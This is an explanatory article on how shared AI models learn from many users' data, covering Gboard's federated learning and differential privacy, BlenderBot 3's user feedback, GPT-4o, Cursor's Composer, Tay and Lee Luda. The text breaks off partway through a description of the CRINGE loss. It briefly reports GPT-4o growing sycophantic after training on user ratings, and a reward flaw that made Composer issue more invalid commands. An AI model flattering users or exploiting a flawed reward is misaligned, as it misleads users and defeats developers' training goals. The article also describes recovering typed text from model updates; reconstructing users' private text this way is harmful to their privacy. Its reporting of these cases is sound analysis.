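# Updating one shared AI model from many users' interactions

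## How one shared model learns from many users

Pooled learning means changing one shared AI model with data or feedback from many of its users, so that what one person types or rates can affect the answers everyone else gets. Web search engines did something similar long before chatbots. Among language models, the cases with good public evidence include Gboard, Google's phone keyboard; BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta put on a public website in 2022; GPT-4o, which OpenAI served through ChatGPT; and Composer, the coding model inside the programming tool Cursor, now called Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016, is probably the most famous case but has the least evidence behind it.

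### What training changes

A language model is a long calculation that predicts what comes next in a text, and its weights are the numbers used in that calculation. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* that Gboard's small models have 2.4 million to 6.4 million weights, depending on the vocabulary. The largest version of BlenderBot 3 had 175 billion. A training step measures how far the model's output is from the desired output on a handful of examples, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce that error, and moves every weight a little in that direction (new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error). The effect of one example is spread over many weights, so developers can't simply delete what one user taught the model. They can save a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint, and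 go back to it later.

Developers almost always train a chatbot on a huge body of general text first and then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller collection that shows the behaviour they want. Meta's team, for example, fine-tuned OPT-175B, an existing general model, on dialogue. Users' own messages can serve as the examples, within limits. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *BlenderBot 3* that the model can imitate the human side of a conversation if both sides play similar roles. This does not work for an assistant, because people give an assistant orders and do not want orders back. A model that imitates users also learns to copy their insults as readily as their jokes.

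In reinforcement learning, the model writes a response, a procedure gives it a score called the reward signal, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The model therefore needs no example to copy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this procedure for ChatGPT, where the score combines several signals: whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. How much each signal counts relative to the others shapes the final model.

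Users, however, rate very few of the responses they read. In the BlenderBot 3 data analysed in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), fewer than one in twenty of the bot's messages got a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Developers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, on the rated responses to predict how people would rate the others. They then use its predictions as the reward signal for training the main model. The reward model can score millions of responses without further ratings from users, but any errors in its predictions also misdirect the main model's training.

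### Three places where a system can adapt

A chatbot can appear to learn from its user without any change to its weights. If someone tells a cooking assistant about a nut allergy, it leaves out nuts for the rest of the conversation because that message is still in its context, the text the model processes before each reply. A new conversation doesn't include the message, so the assistant may suggest nuts again.

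The system can also store information for a single user, usually as a written note that software adds to the context next time. For example, if a user mentioned a black cat, BlenderBot 3 could store the line "I have a black cat" and retrieve it later. A developer can instead keep a small set of extra weights for one customer or one code repository. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using a model with 9 billion weights on 109 tasks in four environments. Keeping past attempts in the context raised the average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to 51.6%. Nearly all of the improvement came without changing any weights, so visible improvement with use is weak evidence that anyone is training the system. Both approaches leave the base model unchanged for everyone else.

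Pooled learning changes the weights that serve every user. For example, enough conversations about allergies might teach the shared model to ask about them before suggesting a recipe, even when it is talking to someone who took no part in those conversations. Notes in the context require no training and take effect on the next task, whereas updating the weights requires expensive training. Mirtaheri and colleagues also point out that an update that helps with one task can hurt others.

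### The loop

Developers who pool data from users repeat roughly the same steps, though they differ in the order they follow and in how much care they give each step.

1. Deploy: the developer serves one checkpoint to its users.
2. Collect: software records some of what those users do, such as their messages, ratings, edits and complaints.
3. Turn it into a signal: somebody decides what the behaviour means for training, for instance that a thumbs-down counts against a reply, or what to make of a user who simply leaves.
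4. Screen: the developer removes or discounts spam, abuse, dishonest ratings and personal details.
5. Combine: the developer merges many people's contributions, which means settling how much any one person can count and what happens when people disagree.
6. Train: the merged signal moves the weights and produces a new checkpoint.
7. Test: the developer runs the new checkpoint through fixed evaluations, and often through an A/B test, in which two random groups of users get two versions.
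8. Release: the new checkpoint replaces the old one, which the developer keeps in case of a rollback.

Users then react to the new version, and their reactions are the next round's data.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor updates its Composer model in cycles of about five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, turns them into reward signals, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs evaluations, including its own CursorBench, and deploys the updated model if nothing has got significantly worse.

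In Gboard's original system, each phone trained on its owner's typing before sending anything to the server. It then sent the resulting change in weights, and the server averaged the changes from at least 6,500 phones in every round. Each phone's change makes up 1/6,500 of an average over 6,500 phones, so one person's unusual typing barely affects the result, while a habit that thousands of people share has a noticeable effect. Google has since moved the training off the phone. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones upload encrypted training data and the servers do the rest.

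### Why developers want users' data

The obvious alternative to learning from users is to pay annotators. Careful instructions help annotators produce good labels, but they also determine what the annotators talk about. Shuster and colleagues doubt that topics chosen by researchers will match what ordinary users want, especially as that changes. Paying annotators also gets expensive at scale. Xu and colleagues at Meta worry that a model that behaves well in conversations with annotators may behave unsafely when real users push it in directions no annotator tried.

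Cursor's developers can closely simulate the computer that Composer practises coding on, but the person giving it instructions is much harder to simulate. Models that imitate users exist, but they introduce errors. Jackson and colleagues use real interactions to remove that source of error.

Many ordinary users don't care enough to give useful feedback, and some try to sabotage the model, as both Meta papers acknowledge. To address this, Meta built its reward model from both paid workers' annotations and user feedback. OpenAI also uses user data to supplement other training data, fine-tuning on ideal responses written by humans or by existing models before it uses any reward signal.

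A fix found with one user can also help all the rest. If a few hundred programmers reject the same clumsy edit, Composer can stop proposing it to people who have never seen it. The case for sharing is stronger for a keyboard, because one phone holds too little typing to show which new phrases are becoming common in a language. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023) say in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* that the product benefits from models derived from many users' typing. They present Gboard's privacy protections as the way to get that benefit while the raw text stays on the phone.

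### Why it is risky

A shared model spreads mistakes as widely as fixes. If it learns a misspelling, everyone who uses that language gets it, whereas a misspelling in a phone's private dictionary affects only that phone's user.

This can happen without malice. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to GPT-4o's training as an extra reward signal, alongside other changes, and released a model so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. Most of the ratings were presumably sincere, but people sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. Developers can also cause the problem in step 3 of the loop, when they turn behaviour into a score. Cursor's team at first discarded every example in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer was therefore never penalised for invalid commands, and training made them more common on tasks that it was likely to fail.

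A shared model also poses a privacy risk, because it can memorise parts of its training text and could then suggest one person's words on somebody else's phone. To reduce this risk, Xu and colleagues at Google put a mathematical limit on how much any one device's data can change the model.

### Online learning and batch retraining

In online learning, the model's weights change continuously as interactions arrive. In batch retraining, the developer collects interactions for hours, weeks or months, trains on them together and releases a new version. Online learning reacts faster, but it leaves no natural point for testing a version before users get it. Batch retraining allows for testing before each release, but by the time training starts, the data may describe the mistakes of a version that has since been replaced.

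The remedy for staleness is to use on-policy data, meaning interactions with the same version of the model that is being trained. Jackson and colleagues give keeping their data on-policy as a main reason for their short cycle. They don't update after every interaction, though, because their feedback is noisy and they need large batches of it to see any progress.

| System | What the developer collected | How often the shared weights changed | What the developer has not disclosed |
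|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (Microsoft, 2016) | Messages that people sent to the bot; what Microsoft kept for training is unknown | Unknown | How Tay learned, including whether users' messages changed any weights |
| Gboard (Google) | At first, weight changes that phones computed from typing; in the newer system, encrypted training data | With each new model, after weeks or months of training: three weeks for a recent English model, two months for its predecessor, according to Daly and colleagues | A release schedule for each language |
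| BlenderBot 3 (Meta, 2022) | Conversations, thumbs up or down, and reasons for dislikes, from consenting adults in the United States | In large batches; a retrained successor, BlenderBot 3x, followed in 2023 | Conversations that users chose not to share |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Among other things, thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Five major updates in about a year, by OpenAI's count | How much each reward signal counted, and how many ratings went in |
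| Composer (Cursor, now Grok Build) | Billions of tokens of user interactions per cycle | As often as every five hours | The full reward formula, and how many users feed each cycle |

The four systems with published methods learn from their users in batches or rounds of training, so the common description of such systems as learning in real time is wrong, or at least misleading. The full title of the BlenderBot 3 report calls the bot an agent that "continually" learns, but according to a footnote on that word, training happens in "successive large batches" and "the model is not updated online". OpenAI ran new training for each of GPT-4o's updates, so a user's thumbs-down could not affect the model's weights until a new version came out. Gboard's weights change with every round of training, but only on Google's side. Phones get a new model after hundreds or thousands of rounds, once it has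 passed its tests. Composer's developers call their method "real-time RL", but it also learns in batches, and a programmer's complaint takes several hours, at the earliest, to affect the model they use.

The idea that a shared model learns from its users in real time took hold with Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, called Tay an experiment in "real-time machine learning" while the scandal over its offensive tweets was still fresh. INSS (2026), an Israeli security research institute, still used Tay to show that interaction with users can quickly redirect a model. But the cause of the tweets is uncertain, because Microsoft never published how Tay learned. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* notes that the company initially released few details, and that outsiders took the bot to be similar to XiaoIce, an earlier Microsoft chatbot in China, or based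 on it. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* briefly describes the pre-launch data as a combination of anonymised public text and lines by professional comedians.

Microsoft said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", so that the experience could become "more personalized for you" (quoted in Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay*, 2016). Taken literally, this means Tay would adapt to the individual user. The description fits both a bot that kept notes on each person without changing any weights and one that retrained a shared model on everything it received.

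## Training on users' devices or on a central server

A developer who wants a model to learn from its users must first decide where to store their data. The developers of BlenderBot 3, GPT-4o and Composer collected it on their own servers and trained there. For years, Google's keyboard team left people's typing on their phones and sent the model there to be trained. The choice affects who can read the data and how large the shared model can be.

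### What central collection allows and exposes

A developer that keeps the conversations on its own servers can read them. If a new version starts giving strange answers, engineers can search the training data for the cause and correct any wrong labels. They can also relabel all the data if they change their minds about what a good answer looks like. They can delete one person's conversations before the next training run, but this doesn't change a model already trained on them. Servers can also train models too large for any phone, so developers of large chatbots have had little choice but to train on servers.

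This access is also a risk, because any data the developer's staff can read can also be stolen or obtained by court order. Removing names helps less than people expect. As McMahan, Moore and colleagues warned in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), people in an "anonymized" dataset can be identified by matching it with other data. Removing names can also make data harder to delete. For example, Gboard users can choose to donate recordings of their dictation, usually up to 15 seconds long. Google keeps the recordings for up to 18 months, and human reviewers may hear them. According to Google's *Learn how Gboard gets better*, the company does not link these recordings to the donor's account. Donors who change their minds can stop sending new recordings but can't access the old ones to delete them.

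Chatbot companies usually ask for consent through a setting that is already on. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all trained on consumers' chats unless the user opted out. ChatGPT users could do so by turning off "Improve the model for everyone" under Data Controls, and Claude users had a similar switch in their privacy settings. Gemini users had to turn off the setting that saves their activity, which also meant giving up their chat history. All three companies exempted business accounts by default. These defaults can change within months, so the current settings are worth checking. Anthropic, for example, kept most consumer chats out of training until it changed its terms in August 2025.

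### Lee Luda

A South Korean case shows that a vague clause in the terms of service can count for little. ScatterLab ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, which collected people's private messages from KakaoTalk, a popular messaging service. It used the messages to build Lee Luda (also written Iruda), a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. The bot attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in less than a month. In January 2021, after complaints about the bot's racist, homophobic and ableist remarks, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission opened an investigation.

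The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* reports that the commission found ScatterLab had trained the model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. The company had also put 100 million messages by women in their twenties into a database. Lee Luda answered by picking one of these, so it repeated private messages by design, whereas a model trained on such messages may repeat one by accident. The company had also posted 1,431 messages on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, which revealed 22 first names and 34 locations.

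ScatterLab argued that users, by logging in to its two apps, had accepted terms that mentioned "new service development". The commission ruled that nobody could have foreseen a chatbot from those words. In April 2021 it fined the company 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations. Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* reports that one violation was failing to destroy the data of people who had closed their accounts, although central storage made deletion possible.

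The fine came to about 170 won for each person whose messages ScatterLab used. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, in a civil case in June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court awarded the people who sued up to 400,000 won each. The court rejected the arguments that ScatterLab had disguised identities well enough and that training a chatbot was "scientific research", which needs no consent. The company appealed, according to MLex's *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*.

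The commission's case over Lee Luda was about the company building one service with messages that people had given to another. It was not about users corrupting the bot, although people sometimes describe Lee Luda that way.

### Federated averaging

In federated learning the model travels to the data. McMahan and colleagues gave the approach its name and its standard algorithm, federated averaging. One round goes like this:

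1. The server picks a random set of the available phones and sends each of them the current weights.
2. Each phone splits its own examples into small batches and takes a training step on each batch, sometimes going through all its examples several times.
3. Each phone sends back its new weights or, what amounts to the same thing, the change from the old ones. This is its update.
4. The server averages what it receives, counting each phone in proportion to its number of examples. The result is the shared model for the next round.

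As a formula:

w_new = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k

Here w_k stands for the weights that phone k sends back, n_k for the number of examples on that phone, and n for the total number of examples across all phones in the round.

For example, three users might have 10, 30 and 60 examples, and their phones might send changes of +1.0, 0 and −0.5 for a single weight. The average weighted by number of examples is (10 × 1.0 + 30 × 0 + 60 × −0.5) / 100 = −0.20. If every phone counted equally, the average would be (1.0 + 0 − 0.5) / 3, or about +0.17. The same data would therefore move the shared weight in opposite directions. Counting every example equally gives more influence to people who type more, whereas counting every phone equally gives each person the same influence. Neither method is neutral, and choosing between them is harder when users disagree about what a chatbot should say.

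In each round, the server sends every phone the same starting weights because averaging can fail when networks start from different ones. McMahan and colleagues tested this by averaging two small networks for recognising handwritten digits. The result was bad when the networks had started from different random weights, but better than either network when they had started from the same weights and then trained on different samples.

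The phones do so much of the training themselves because their connections are slow. McMahan and colleagues assumed an upload speed of 1 megabyte per second or less, while a charging phone has computing power to spare. When each phone took many training steps before sending its result, training needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than when each phone sent its result after every step.

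### Clipping and noise

Keeping users' text on their phones does not stop the model from memorising it. Google Research's *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) lists phone numbers, addresses and credit card numbers among the things a model should not retain, and states that federated learning alone does not address this. Apple researchers explain in *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023) that an update has to carry a lot of information about the data, or the model would learn nothing from it.

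In Google's remedy, the phone first clips its update by measuring the update's overall size (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) and, if that exceeds a fixed limit, scaling the whole update down to the limit. With a limit of 5, an update of size 20 shrinks to a quarter of its size and one of size 3 stays as it is. The server then adds random noise to the combined updates, and the limit determines how much noise the server must add.

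For Gboard's British English model, Xu and colleagues used a limit of 5, at least 6,500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 7. One phone can therefore move a round's average by at most 5/6500, or about 0.0008. The noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of 7 × 5 = 35 before the server divides by the number of phones, and 35/6500, or about 0.005, afterwards, which is seven times the most that any one phone could contribute. The model still learns because changes common to thousands of phones' updates add up from round to round, while much of the noise cancels out.

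This simplifies the algorithm. Xu and colleagues add the noise to the running total of all updates so far, and they use momentum, which carries part of each round's change into later rounds. A phone can also take part more than once. The 5/6500 limit therefore applies to one phone's effect on one round's average, and the phone's total effect on the finished model can be larger. The algorithm also divides the sum by the number of phones instead of weighting updates by number of examples, so a heavy typist counts for no more than anyone else who reaches the limit.

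Clipping and noise together provide a guarantee called differential privacy. Because the noise is random, the same data could have produced many slightly different models, some more likely than others. The guarantee limits how much those likelihoods can change if the developer adds or removes all of one phone's data. Google states the limit as a number called ρ (rho). A ρ of zero would mean that one phone's data made no difference, and larger values mean weaker protection.

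The guarantee is much looser than the phrase "mathematical limit" suggests. Xu and colleagues trained models with ρ values between 0.2 and 2, and they point out that the US Census Bureau accepted a value above 2.6. But they also convert some of their results into ε (epsilon), the more common measure, and a ρ of 0.89 becomes an ε of about 9. By the standard definition, an ε of 9 allows some outcomes to be about 8,000 times as likely with one person's data as without it. That is a worst case, and the real leakage is probably far smaller.

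### Recovering typed words from an update

Noise that the server adds protects the finished model but not the update a device sends, because the server receives the update before adding the noise. McMahan and colleagues noted in a 2016 footnote that for some simple models, an update reveals exactly which words a person typed.

Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, showed that the problem affects Gboard's own model. They extracted the next-word model from the app, trained it on a collection of text messages as a phone would, and compared the weights before and after. Training makes the words a user typed more likely and other words less likely, so the difference in weights reveals the typed words. They then used the trained model to guess the order of the words, and often reconstructed whole sentences. They recovered the words about as well from 256 sentences as from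 16. Unusual names and slang were safer, because the model replaced any word outside its 9,502-entry dictionary with a single "unknown" symbol.

The attack requires access to an individual phone's update, which in practice only Google or an intruder on its servers would have. Suliman and Leith simulated the updates and did not intercept anyone's typing. Zhang and colleagues state that Google's service combines the updates immediately, without logging them, and that access controls and code reviews prevent engineers from accessing them. The attack therefore doesn't show that anyone read users' messages, but it does show that users were relying on Google's internal rules, even though the appeal of federated learning was supposed to be that they wouldn't have to.

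Suliman and Leith tested adding the noise on the phone. Moderate noise barely hindered them in recovering the text, since they could filter out most of the false words it produced. Enough noise to hide the text also ruined the model. Differential privacy as Gboard used it therefore addresses a different threat, someone extracting one person's text from the released model.

Secure aggregation lets the server add up the phones' updates without revealing any single update. Suppose two phones are reporting the numbers 3 and 5. They agree on a secret number, say 40, which one adds and the other subtracts. The server receives 43 and −35, which don't reveal the original numbers but still add up to 8. The real protocol does this with thousands of phones and millions of weights, and it still works when phones drop out halfway.

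Suliman and Leith were not satisfied with this either, because the phones need a trustworthy way to exchange their secrets. If Google runs that exchange as well, a dishonest server could pose as all the other phones and subtract their contributions from the total. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on the key exchange working properly and enough participants being honest. As further protection, they add a little noise on each phone. The noise is far less than one phone would need to hide its text alone, but it adds up across thousands of phones. Secure aggregation also prevents the server from checking individual updates for sabotage, because it can't see them.

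### Gboard in 2023

By mid-2023 Google had trained and released more than twenty Gboard models with differential privacy. In live tests, the gain depended mostly on what the new model replaced. In German, where the old system counted word sequences, the new model's next-word predictions were right 12.5% more often. In US English, where it replaced a neural network trained without privacy protection, accuracy rose by 0.1% and users picked the new model's suggestions 0.4% less often. Privacy protection therefore had almost no effect on quality, at least for a small model with millions of users.

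Training with more phones per round protects each user's privacy better, because Google can add more noise to the total without making the average noisier. Xu and colleagues compared training with 500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 0.54 against training with 6,500 phones and a multiplier of 7. The models were about equally good because the noise divided by the number of phones was nearly the same (0.54/500 and 7/6,500). The larger group had thirteen times as much noise added to its total.

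Smaller languages get less of this benefit. Google estimated that it could draw on 0.83 million devices for Portuguese in Portugal and 16.6 million in Brazil. A phone in Portugal could take part up to eight times in 530 rounds, which gave a ρ of 1.86, while a phone in Brazil took part at most three times in 3,600 rounds, which gave a ρ of 0.45. Google made each phone wait between two and six days before taking part again. Training the model on public web text first saved about 1,000 rounds of training on users' typing.

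Google trained two of the models, for US English and for Spanish in Spain, with secure aggregation as well. The US English model reached a ρ of 0.25, compared with 1.31 for its predecessor. Most of that improvement came from better pre-training and longer waits between turns, so it is weak evidence about the effect of secure aggregation. Secure aggregation also made training noticeably slower.

### Synthetic text and sealed servers

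*Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025, every Gboard language model in production that had trained on users' data had used federated learning and differential privacy. Google also reduced its need for that data by asking a large language model to invent phone conversations, with prompts such as "Imagine you are a user messaging family on a mobile phone." Small models that trained first on this synthetic text predicted the next word 22.8% better, in relative terms, than models that trained first on web pages. Engineers can also read and correct synthetic text, which they can't do with real typing that stays on users' phones. But Xu and Zhang report that further training on users' typing still improved the models significantly and remained critical for release.

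They also describe an indirect way for users' typing to shape a model too big for a phone. Google trains a small model privately on users' phones and uses it to help estimate which synthetic examples resemble real typing. When Google trains the larger model behind Gboard's proofreading feature, it gives those examples more weight and doesn't use the typing itself.

A language model can't learn a word that is missing from its vocabulary, and finding the missing words is a privacy risk because they include passwords as well as slang. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) describes a method that finds common words one letter at a time. Once enough people have typed words beginning with "CO", the phone of someone who typed "COVID-19" votes for "COV" and reveals nothing more. The phones add noise to their votes, and each stage uses 500,000 people.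 The words found this way made up 16.8% of the missing words people typed in English. The method needs millions of users, so Google looked for another that would work in smaller languages.

Google chose trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor. The company operating the machine normally cannot read what is inside them, and outsiders can verify which program they are running. Google first used them in Gboard to find new words, as Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* explained in March 2025. In October 2026, Daly and colleagues announced that Google was also using them to train Gboard models.

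In the new system, the phone checks a public log that lists the programs allowed to use its data, then encrypts its training examples and uploads them. A key service, itself running in sealed hardware, gives the decryption keys only to the listed programs and is meant to stop doing so after a set period (30 days in one example). The program clips and adds noise much as before, but on the server, and releases only the protected model. Outside auditors can read the program's code to check that it does this, which they could not do for the server side of the old system.

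Daly and colleagues also report that the old system drew unevenly on users' phones. In 38 days of training a Japanese model, 35.5 million phones were available at some point but only 8.5 million contributed. Most of the others were never selected, and 6.5 million were selected but could not finish. Phones that were available often, or when few others were, had a better chance of contributing, so the old models gave more weight to people who charge their phones at odd times. The new system collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days and used all of it evenly.

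Because Google has all the data before training starts, it can also space out each phone's turns as widely as possible, which reduces the noise needed for a given level of privacy. In a test with 3.5 million devices in each group, the best new English model had a ρ of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model already in use, and people typed just as fast with it.

The new system has so far trained models of up to 10 million weights, which is tiny for a chatbot. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that the current sealed hardware has known security weaknesses. Users also have to trust the chips, made by AMD and Intel, and whoever checks the public log, instead of trusting Google's access rules as they did with the old system.

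The new system also changes what "federated" means. Google still tells Gboard users on its help page that federated learning "doesn't send the text you speak or type to Google". That described the old system well, but phones in the new one upload their training data, in a form that Google's staff shouldn't be able to read. Google researchers had already redefined the term in 2024 around users' control of their data rather than where the computing happens. The new definition is defensible, but few users will have read it. Federated learning is on by default in Gboard, and users can opt out by turning off "Improve for everyone" in the keyboard's privacy settings.

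Chatbots may eventually get something similar. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, from October 2025, describes a language model that reads users' AI conversations inside sealed hardware and answers questions such as "is the user frustrated?" Developers see only totals with random noise added. They could learn, without reading anyone's chat, that a feature annoys people, but totals are much less useful for training than the conversations themselves.

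### What privacy methods cannot limit

All these methods limit what one person can add to the shared model but, by design, not what most people add together. Zhang and colleagues write that a keyboard model should "capture common patterns typed by many users" and leave out what is unique to an individual.

In the British English example, if all 6,500 phones send updates of the maximum size in the same direction, the average moves by the full 5, which is 6,500 times as far as one phone could move it. Clipping treats these updates the same way whether they reflect a newly popular word or a spelling mistake that all the users make. It also doesn't stop someone who controls hundreds of phones, because the limit applies to each phone separately, so other defences are needed against such attacks.

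For a chatbot, the habit that users share could be a liking for flattery. If OpenAI had applied clipping, noise and secure aggregation to every thumbs-up for GPT-4o, nobody could have traced a rating back to the person who gave it, but the preference those ratings had in common would still have reached the model almost intact.

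## Turning users' reactions into a training signal: BlenderBot 3

A phone keyboard's model can learn directly from what users type, because the next word they type is the word it should have predicted. A chatbot's users rate a reply, complain, change the subject or leave rather than type the ideal reply, so the developer has to infer from their reactions whether the reply was good. Meta's BlenderBot 3 is probably the best public record of how well this works with ordinary users, because Meta published the conversations, the ratings and a comparison of several ways to train on them.

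### What each kind of feedback misses

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is easy to interpret, but users rarely give one, and because it applies to the whole message, the developer doesn't learn which sentence was wrong or what the bot should have written instead. Users also show approval mainly in certain kinds of conversation. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the heart that users of Meta's later assistant, Meta AI, can attach to a message. About one message in a thousand got a heart, mostly in emotional chats, recommendations and personal writing, and often as a way of saying goodbye. Users tended not to reward refusals, even justified ones. When Meta trained a model to earn hearts, it received up to 28% more of them in a live test, and its tone became noticeably bubblier. Models trained too much this way kept signing off with lines like "Bye!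 Sending Love!"

Choosing a reason from a menu helps narrow down what was wrong with a disliked message, but it doesn't supply a better one. Before launching BlenderBot 3, Meta paid people to chat with earlier bots and give several kinds of feedback, then compared the results of training on each kind. Shuster and colleagues report that 33.2% of BlenderBot 2's responses were good before this training. Training on free-text comments raised this to 37.0%, thumbs to 37.8% (with the better of two training methods), and improved replies written by the workers to 40.3%. Corrections to the bot's intermediate steps, such as a better search query, raised it to 42.0%, and combining those corrections with the thumbs raised it to 47.0%. With a second bot, training on thumbs helped more than training on written replies, so the order of those two is uncertain, but corrections to the steps were the best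 single kind of feedback for both bots. They also take the most work, and few people will rewrite a chatbot's search query without being paid.

Users' own messages are plentiful, and a model can learn to imitate them without anyone rating them. This worked well in LIGHT, a text adventure game in which people and bots played characters and the game scored people on how well they played their parts. BlenderBot 3's users had no such incentive, and independent annotators judged a third of their messages bad.

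Developers can also watch what people do. A coding tool can record whether a programmer keeps an edit, and a shop can record whether a customer buys anything. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which studies a small model that learns on the job, points out that politeness doesn't distort actions as it does words. A customer who has given up may still write a polite thank-you, but won't make a purchase. Returned items and cancelled bookings can also reveal some mistakes that the user couldn't see at the time, but developers have to wait for these signals. Behaviour is biased too. A click shows that someone preferred one option to the others on the screen, but all of them may have been poor, and a programmer may keep an edit because nobody has noticed the bug in it.

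The user's next message can contain more information than any of these, since people often explain what they wanted, but a person or a model has to interpret it. Meta trained BlenderBot 3's successor mainly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### The deployment

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022, on a public website. Meta told users in the terms that it could release their conversations for research, and let them untick a box to keep any conversation out. Every message from the bot had a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down beside it. After a thumbs-down, a menu let the user mark the message as off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or bad for some other reason. The bot then apologised with a stock phrase and sometimes asked what it could have done better. Meta used the thumbs and the menu choices for its retraining, and left the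 free-text answers for a separate study.

BlenderBot 3 checked the user's messages and its own with a safety classifier (a model that sorts messages into safe and unsafe) and a list of keywords. If either check flagged a message, the bot changed the subject.

Xu and colleagues at Meta collected more than 353,000 conversations, containing 6.2 million messages and 155,000 pieces of feedback. For their experiments they used a fixed subset of 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. In that subset only 31% of users gave at least one rating, so the ratings come from a minority of users. 19% of conversations contained a rating, and users liked 2.3% of the bot's messages and disliked 2.2%.

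Some users came to provoke the bot. Xu and colleagues counted a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, and they describe the result as about 70% standard and 30% adversarial. In the frozen subset, 26% of conversations and 29% of users' messages were adversarial. The researchers call the threshold relatively arbitrary. At a threshold of 1%, 47% of conversations count as adversarial.

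The share of hostile users also depended on how people had heard of the bot. Before the launch, Meta recruited a small group through advertisements, and they behaved much better. After news stories and social media posts appeared, many visitors wanted to talk about divisive politics, or about Facebook, Meta and its chief executive. Testing a feedback system on invited users may therefore be a poor guide to what the public will send.

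Hostile users drew out worse behaviour from the bot, though it remained far more polite than they were. Annotators judged 75% of users' messages good in standard conversations and 45% in adversarial ones, compared with 85% and 77% of the bot's messages. The bot wrote something inappropriate in 0.6% of its messages in standard conversations and 2.4% in adversarial ones.

### How far annotators agreed with the ratings

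To check the ratings, Xu and colleagues had three paid annotators judge each of several thousand rated messages, and took the majority vote.

| What the user did with the bot's message | Share that annotators judged good |
|---|---|
| Liked it | 89.7% |
| Gave no rating | 82.5% |
| Disliked it for some other reason | 70.5% |
| Disliked it as nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Disliked it as inappropriate | 45.8% |
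| Disliked it as off topic | 38.4% |

A like only slightly raises the chance that a message is good, since annotators judged 82.5% of the unrated messages good anyway. A dislike is more informative but far from a reliable label. When each category is weighted by its size, annotators considered about half of disliked messages good.

An earlier check by Shuster and colleagues gave quite different results. Annotators agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. That check used a smaller version of the bot and counted a message as bad if any one of three annotators disliked it. This rule confirms more dislikes and fewer likes, so the measured agreement with users depends partly on how the researchers count votes.

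Users can also disagree with annotators in good faith. Small talk is hard to judge, and paid annotators disagree with one another about it too. A user who marks a reply as off topic knows what they meant to ask, which the annotator can only guess. Even in adversarial conversations, annotators approved of 81% of the messages users liked, compared with 77% of the unrated ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback in these conversations may be genuine, even though the users were rude.

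### The reward model

Xu and colleagues trained Meta's reward model, a language model with 400 million weights, to sort messages into good and bad. They had 94,428 ratings from users and 22,928 judgements from paid annotators, and tested the model on messages where three annotators had all agreed.

The reward model was right 80.7% of the time when trained on users' ratings alone. This rose to 82.0% when Meta left out users whose ratings too often contradicted the model's predictions. Meta had developed this filter on a benchmark for detecting trolls. Accuracy was 88.8% with the paid judgements alone and 89.2% with both sources.

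Each paid judgement was far more useful than a user's rating. In a separate series of runs, 1,931 paid judgements produced a more accurate reward model (82.5%) than about 80,000 user ratings did (80.7%). Once Meta had 19,000 paid judgements, adding all the users' ratings improved accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. The comparison favours the paid judgements, though, because paid annotators also decided the right answers in the test. A reward model that had learned the preferences of BlenderBot's users would be marked wrong wherever those preferences differed from the annotators'.

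Meta added existing collections of safe and unsafe messages for the version it eventually used. Accuracy on good and bad replies fell slightly, to 87.5%, while accuracy on safe and unsafe messages rose to 98.2%.

### The Cringe loss

Meta could now label every message the bot had sent. The model can simply imitate the good ones, but the bad ones are harder to train on because the developer knows that a reply was wrong but not what should have replaced it. *The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) proposes taking the alternative from the model itself.

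Suppose someone asks the bot about dogs and it replies "I love pizza", which the reward model labels as bad. A language model writes by giving every possible next word (strictly, every token) a score and favouring the high ones. For the word "pizza", training works like this:

1. The software looks up which other words the model scored highest at that point, perhaps "dogs", "them" and "animals".
2. It draws one of these at random, favouring those with higher scores. Say it draws "dogs".
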